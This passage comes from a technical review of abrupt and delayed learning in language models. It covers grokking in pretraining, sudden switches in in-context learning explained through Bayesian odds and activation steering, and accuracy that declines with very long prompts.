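In the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit were starting to exchange information before the circuit was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. This is another sign of hidden progress, this time in a model trained on real text. The coefficient fell while the previous-token heads were developing, which suggests the model was becoming simpler, but the researchers don't know exactly how.

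The method is better at dating changes than at forecasting them, because the stage boundaries come from the shape of the curve and are clear only once training has passed them. Hoogland and colleagues also don't show that changes in degeneracy cause the changes in the model, despite the word "drives" in their title. The method's main advantage is that researchers can measure the coefficient without knowing in advance what the model will learn.

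### Does grokking occur in one-pass pretraining?

Most pretraining goes through its data about once, so there is usually no period when the model has fitted all its training data but doesn't yet generalise. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) agree in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that large language models don't grok all their data at the same time, but they report "local grokking" within groups of related data.

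The researchers used ten checkpoints of OLMoE and samples from mathematics, code, common-sense questions and scientific text. They counted a training text as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They grouped the texts by when the model memorised them, grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, and matched the groups by similarity of content. In the matched groups, accuracy on the questions rose well after the training loss had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

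The main problem is the definition of memorisation, because the model can have a low loss on a text before training on it, having learned from similar texts. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and note that earlier work might have called it generalisation. Sorting the benchmark questions by when the model first gets them right also guarantees a rise in each group's accuracy at that point. The evidence for grokking therefore rests on the delay between groups, which depends on how well the researchers matched the groups.

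For each text, OLMoE selects experts (separate parts of the network) in every layer. Li and colleagues also found that these selections became more similar across texts after the loss had levelled off. This similarity correlated with benchmark accuracy, with absolute coefficients of 0.93 to 0.98 across the four subjects. With at most ten checkpoints, though, any two quantities that change steadily during training are likely to correlate strongly.

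*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) raises two further objections to Li and colleagues' work. They fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before running the benchmarks, so some of the delay might come from fine-tuning. They also had no held-out set of the same kind as the training data.

To create something closer to a held-out set, Muckatira and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in grammar, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". For each pair, they searched the training text for the shortest phrase that shows the difference, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". They put pairs with a phrase that appeared word for word in the exposed group and the rest in the unexposed group. They then trained models with 60 million weights for 2,000 steps from three random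 starts and recorded when each group reached 80% accuracy.

For five of the six testable grammatical patterns, the unexposed group usually reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps later. Random groups of the same sizes rarely showed such a long delay. The sixth showed no delay. The log of the probability ratio between the right and wrong sentences generally improved over the same period as accuracy, so the 80% threshold probably doesn't explain the delay. Models with 35 and 130 million weights generally showed a delay too.

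This is better evidence of delayed generalisation in pretraining, but it doesn't show grokking, because the training loss was falling throughout and so the models hadn't finished fitting their data. Phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, which would make them easier even without memorisation, and the random groups don't control for this. A phrase could also count as exposed if it first appeared after the model had reached 80%. Randomly choosing which phrases to add to the training text would remove these problems.

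Grokking may be more likely when a model trains on the same text many times. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that performance sometimes rose, declined and then rose again when models were trained on reused data. The paper compares the second rise to grokking, but does not establish whether the model had moved from memorising to a more general solution.

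## Does accuracy also stall and then jump as a prompt gets longer?

A trained model's accuracy can stay near zero for the first few examples in a prompt and then rise steeply, even though its weights don't change. This happens mainly when the examples demonstrate a task the model initially treats as very unlikely, such as addition with a distorted rule. On more ordinary tasks, accuracy usually improves gradually with more examples and then levels off. In very long prompts, it often falls.

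### How steady evidence can produce a sudden rise

Many researchers describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In this account, a model starts with a probability for each task the prompt might be demonstrating, and every example raises some of these probabilities and lowers others.

Suppose there are two candidate tasks, and the odds of the right one are 1 to 1,000 before the first example. Suppose also that each example is twice as probable under the right task as under the wrong one, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds then double with every example:

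$$\text{odds} = \frac{2^n}{1{,}000}, \qquad p = \frac{\text{odds}}{1 + \text{odds}}$$

If only the right task gives the right answer, $p$ is also the probability of a right answer, and the loss is $-\ln p$:

| Examples | Odds of the right task | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 3% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 51% | 0.7 |
| 15 | 33 | 97% | 0.03 |

Each example provides the same amount of evidence, but the first five raise the probability by 3 percentage points and the next five by 47. Lower starting odds make the flat stretch longer without making the rise slower. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000, the probability reaches 50% after 20 examples instead of 10, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes about six examples in both cases.

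In the simple model of training, the product of two weights follows the same S-shaped curve, with training time in place of the number of examples. The shape of the curve therefore can't show whether a model is adjusting weights or accumulating evidence. The loss is more informative because here it falls by about 0.7 with each of the first few examples, whereas in abrupt learning it hardly changes during the plateau.

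### Switching from one task to another

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, recorded a switch of this kind in GPT-4. They gave it examples of a distorted version of addition and measured how often its answers followed the distorted rule and how often they followed ordinary addition:

| Examples | Distorted rule | Ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
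| 1 | 2% | 64% |
| 2 | 4% | 66% |
| 4 | 40% | 51% |
| 8 | 76% | 21% |
| 16 | 83% | 15% |

The first examples mostly made GPT-4 better at ordinary addition, which is far more common in its training data. Accuracy on the distorted rule rose by about 18 points per example between the second and fourth examples, but by only about 1 point per example after the eighth. Answers that followed the distorted rule became more common as answers that followed ordinary addition became less common, which is better evidence of a switch between tasks than a steep accuracy curve alone.

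The table also allows a rough check of the Bayesian account. The ratio of distorted to ordinary answers tripled with each example between the first and the fourth, which is close to what a constant likelihood ratio predicts. Between the eighth and the sixteenth, it grew by only about 5% per example, so later examples counted for much less. (These are shares of answers across many prompts, not the odds within one prompt, so the comparison is only approximate.)

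Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, studied an even simpler choice. They showed GPT-3.5 a sequence of coin flips that repeated a short pattern and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced it. A flip that fits the pattern has probability 1 if the pattern produced it and ½ if a fair coin did, so each such flip doubles the odds in favour of the pattern, as in the worked example.

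GPT-3.5 was at first highly confident that the sequence of coin flips was random, but after enough flips it rapidly became confident that it was not. The switch came at different points for the nine patterns tested. In another experiment, the model had to continue a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, heads. One version of GPT-3.5 went from producing random-looking continuations to following the pattern almost every time. Another version changed more gradually on longer patterns and never became fully reliable.

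Bigelow and colleagues conclude that the models select the single most probable hypothesis, because they expect a weighted average of hypotheses to change gradually. But the weighted average in the worked example goes from 3% to 97% within ten flips. A switch within one or two flips would be clearer evidence of selection.

They also suggest that averaging over prompts may have hidden many such switches in earlier work. If different prompts switch at points spread evenly between 5 and 50 examples, average accuracy rises in a nearly straight line, even though accuracy on each prompt jumps. Averages can hide jumps between the Pythia checkpoints in the same way.

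### Predicting and moving the switch

A later study, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tried to predict where the switch comes. It uses the formula

$$\ln(\text{odds}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ is the logarithm of the starting odds, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence. The constant $\alpha$ reduces the weight of later examples. With $b = -6.9$, $\gamma = 0.69$ and $\alpha = 0$, this is the worked example. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the switch comes after 100 examples instead of 10, and the rise from 10% to 90% stretches from about the 46th example to the 173rd.

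The researchers introduced $\alpha$ because earlier experiments had shown that language models accumulate evidence this way. This pattern doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, which gives equal weight to independent examples that are equally informative.

They tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 examples. In most tasks, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement, and the examples consistently gave the answers of a persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. In another task, the examples labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but with the three labels swapped. In both kinds of task, the probability of the demonstrated answer rose along an S-shaped curve.

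The researchers then changed the starting odds without changing the examples. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. To find the vector for a persona, they subtracted the model's average activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. In the theory, steering adds a constant to the log odds regardless of the number of examples:

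$$\ln(\text{odds}) = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the steering and $a$ is how much the model responds to it. Adding 3.5 to the log odds in the worked example would move the switch from about 10 examples to 5. In Llama, steering towards a persona made the switch come earlier, and steering away from it made it come later. The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.97.

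This experiment supports the idea that low starting odds cause the flat stretch, since the curve moved when only the steering changed. It doesn't show how common such stretches are, because the researchers chose tasks that the model initially considered unlikely but could learn within 128 examples. On tasks with higher starting odds, the probability rose earlier or levelled off sooner. The researchers also fitted the four constants to each task's average responses, and the held-out data came from other steering strengths, not from new tasks. Very strong steering broke the pattern, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

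### When the first examples do harm

Accuracy sometimes falls before it rises. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples in the prompt on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It scored 72.5% with one example and 86.4% with several.

Lin and Lee explain such cases with a theory in which the training tasks are linear functions that fall into groups. Each group has its own typical coefficients and its own typical inputs. An ideal predictor uses the prompt in two ways. It changes the probability of each group, and it adjusts its estimate of the coefficients within each group. For a function that multiplies a single input by a hidden number, the adjusted estimate is

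$$\tilde{w}_m = \frac{w_m + \delta\sum_i x_i y_i}{1 + \delta\sum_i x_i^2}$$

where $w_m$ is the average multiplier in group $m$, and $\delta$ is the variance of the multipliers within the group divided by the variance of the noise. If the group average is 1, the true multiplier is 2, every input is 1 and $\delta = 0.01$, the estimate is 1.09 after 10 examples, 1.5 after 100 and 1.91 after 1,000.

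The probabilities of the groups can change much faster because each example multiplies the odds between them. A few examples therefore mainly determine which group the predictor uses. If that group doesn't quite fit, correcting the estimate takes many more examples.

The error rises at first if the early examples point to the wrong group. The inputs alone can cause this. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by "What is the color of banana?". GPT-3.5 answered the second question in Korean, saying that bananas are yellow, instead of translating it. The example demonstrated translation, but the inputs were questions, so the prompt looked like question answering.

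Lin and Lee prove that the error must rise at some point if the misleading group gives worse predictions than the model makes without examples and the tasks within each group are similar enough. In one of their simulations, the misleading group dominated until there were about 32 examples. The proof is about an ideal predictor of linear functions, so it is only a possible explanation for GPT-3's scores. Xie and colleagues had earlier suggested that the unfamiliar format of a few-shot prompt lowers accuracy at first.

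The modular-arithmetic models of He and colleagues show a similar effect on new tasks. In six-layer models trained on very few tasks, the loss kept rising as the prompt got longer. With an intermediate number of training tasks, the loss jumped after one example and then fell, and with 512 tasks it did not jump. The jump was smaller in shallower models.

He et al. attribute this to competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise. Lin and Lee's theory suggests that memorising could lower accuracy because, after one example, the model may become confident in a stored task that happens to fit that example.

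### A change of method within the prompt

The same arithmetic models can also change how they compute an answer as the prompt gets longer. With few examples, four-layer models use what He and colleagues call ratio matching. If the query is a multiple of an earlier input, the model multiplies that example's answer by the same number. With about ten examples, the four-layer models switch to modular regression, which combines several examples to cover queries that aren't multiples of any one input. Two-layer models keep using ratio matching however many examples the prompt contains.

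Ratio matching and regression should produce very different accuracy curves. Modulo 29, a random query has about a 3% chance of being a multiple of one particular earlier input, and about a 29% chance of being a multiple of at least one of ten, so accuracy from ratio matching would rise slowly. Two examples usually determine the rule, and regression can then solve almost any query. A perfect solver's accuracy would therefore jump sharply after the second example, without any switch between hypotheses.

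The four-layer models need more examples than a perfect solver, so part of their delay comes from the model rather than a lack of information. He and colleagues also saw the change of method inside the network. With two examples, the last layer represented most queries almost identically, except those that matched the ratio of an earlier input. With more examples, it grouped queries by their correct answer.

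Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found a similar reorganisation in Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a grid and gave the model a random walk between neighbouring words. The model never saw the grid, but had to continue the walk with a neighbour of the last word. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to all of that word's neighbours.

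To see whether the model's internal vectors reflected the grid, the researchers measured the distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$ over the last 50 tokens. Two neighbours that are 5 units apart contribute 25 to $E$, which drops to 1 if they move to 1 unit apart. As the prompt got longer, $E$ fell, and a two-dimensional plot of the vectors began to look like the grid. $E$ reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly.

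$E$ would also be zero if all words had identical vectors, but the plots show that the vectors differ. The results were similar, though noisier, when the researchers standardised the vectors. In a preliminary test, changing the vectors along the two directions shown in the plots affected accuracy, which is some evidence that the model uses the grid structure. But the timing alone doesn't show that the reorganisation causes the rise in accuracy.

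Accuracy improved slowly at first and then, from a fairly distinct point, much faster. Park and colleagues checked whether the model could be copying neighbours it had already seen. With 50 words on a ring, a method that needs to have seen the current word only once would succeed about 64% of the time after 50 randomly chosen words and 87% after 100. Neither this curve nor the one for a method that needs to have seen the word twice matched the model's accuracy curve.

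Larger grids needed longer prompts, and the turning point grew as a power of the grid's width. Some of this delay is unavoidable because a 4 × 4 grid has 24 connections to learn and a 10 × 10 grid has 180. Park and colleagues compare the turning point to percolation, where adding random links to a network suddenly joins most of it into one piece. They call the analogy loose because their graphs were small.

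The words' ordinary meanings can compete with the new structure. When the researchers put the days of the week in a new order around a ring, the two main directions of the model's vectors still showed the usual order, and the new order appeared only in the next two. The model still performed well once the prompt was long enough. Its vectors can therefore represent both structures at once, so the model can improve within a prompt without replacing one interpretation with another.

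### Uncertainty can rise before it falls

Qchohi and Rossi also varied prompt length, giving their modular-arithmetic models 1 to 32 examples without further training. Accuracy rose throughout this range. Aleatoric uncertainty fell to a minimum level, while epistemic uncertainty (the disagreement between plausible versions of the weights) first rose and then fell sharply.

The worked example shows why uncertainty can rise as evidence accumulates. The entropy of the two probabilities is 0.14 after five examples, because the model is confident in the wrong task. It rises to 0.69 after ten, when the tasks are about equally likely, and falls to 0.13 after fifteen.

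The resemblance doesn't prove that the arithmetic models work this way. Epistemic uncertainty here is about the weights, while the entropy in the worked example is about the task. A long prompt could also reduce disagreement because all versions of the weights compute the rule correctly. Researchers could distinguish the explanations by checking whether the versions disagree because they favour different rules.

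### Smooth gains with many examples

Experiments with many examples often find smooth improvement instead of a jump. According to a 2025 study by Bigelow and colleagues, earlier work on prompts with up to hundreds of examples found that the loss falls as a power law. Under such a law, quadrupling the number of examples might halve the loss, whatever the starting number, so no particular number marks the start of learning.

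A smooth power law doesn't rule out a stall in accuracy, however. Suppose the loss on the right answer is $L_1/\sqrt{N}$, where $L_1$ is the loss after one example. The probability of the right answer is then:

| Examples | If $L_1 = 3$ | If $L_1 = 7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 22% | 3% |
| 16 | 47% | 17% |
| 64 | 69% | 42% |

With the lower starting loss, the first few examples already improve accuracy noticeably, but with the higher one, accuracy is flat at first, even though the loss follows the same smooth law. So whether accuracy appears to stall can depend mainly on how unlikely the right answer was at the start.

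*AdapShot* (2026) summarises two studies of prompts with many examples. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) reported substantial improvements with hundreds of examples. Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy kept rising as they added examples, particularly on tasks with many possible labels. On such tasks, a longer prompt may help simply because it includes labels that a shorter one left out.

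### When more examples stop helping

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where extra examples stop helping. They tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights on strings of symbols from artificial grammars, so the models couldn't have seen the task in training.

The loss falls on new correct strings, but it also falls on strings with small grammatical errors, so a falling loss doesn't show that a model has learned the grammar. A model can improve on both by learning which symbols to expect. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tested whether the loss could separate correct strings from strings with one error, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as a perfect score. Scores rose with more examples, but with up to 32 examples the average ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral models.

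The researchers estimated how much further a model could improve by comparing its loss on new strings with its loss on strings already in the prompt, which it can copy. In most models, the two losses converged as the prompt got longer. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both losses later rose again as the prompt approached 1,536 examples, or about 77,000 tokens. Llama 2 and OPT models reached the limit of their context windows before their losses converged.

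Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, found a similar curve on a practical task. They tested two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on translation between English or Indonesian and two languages with little training data, Javanese and Sundanese. The prompts contained between 128 and about a million tokens of examples. Translation quality improved at first, levelled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, and then fell in the upper half of the context window, in some cases to about the level without examples or below it.

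Examples with instructions and answers written entirely in the target language helped about as much as at least one of the two kinds of translated sentence pairs. So part of the improvement probably came from seeing more of the language rather than from inferring the task from pairs. A sudden switch between tasks is less likely when much of the benefit comes from seeing more of the language.

Long prompts can also reduce accuracy even when their content is useful. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that adding demonstrations first raised accuracy, then lowered it below its level with no demonstrations. Length alone was enough to cause the decline. Salim and colleagues suggest that attention becomes too spread out, though they didn't test this directly. The effect also depends on the task. *AdapShot* cites work by Zou and colleagues in which models could handle 64,000 tokens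 when they needed only the examples most similar to the query, but some got worse at 16,000 when they had to learn from all the examples.

Most of these measurements come from fairly small models, and stronger models may use long prompts better. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten larger models on 1,899 tasks that require new information from a long context. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. On average, the models solved only 11.8% of the tasks that involved finding laws in data or working with simulated environments. But the main test didn't vary the number of examples, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes as examples are added, and much stronger models have come out since.

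### Is this a form of grokking?

A stall within a prompt can resemble grokking both in the shape of its curve and in the change from one way of answering to another. GPT-4 moved from ordinary addition to the distorted rule, and He and colleagues' four-layer models moved from matching single examples to combining several. He and colleagues compare the need for enough examples in a prompt to the need for enough training data in grokking.

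The mechanism is different, though. In grokking, gradient descent has to build or strengthen the general solution. Within a prompt, the weights are fixed, so the model must already be able to carry out both methods, and the examples determine which one it uses. This change is also temporary, since a new prompt without the examples starts from the original odds.

Learning from a prompt also has no earlier stage in which the model fits its training data. The closest counterpart is Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of the loss on strings already in the prompt with the loss on new strings. The loss is low on repeated strings first, and the loss on new strings later falls to a similar level. This resembles fitting the training data before generalising, but a model can copy a repeated string without having learned anything about the grammar, and the researchers don't report a long delay followed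 by a sudden improvement on new strings.

The decline in accuracy with very long prompts also differs from transience, in which a model loses an in-context ability during training. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, using fewer demonstrations brought accuracy back up to about 68%. Shortening the prompt doesn't reverse transience, because training has changed the model's weights.
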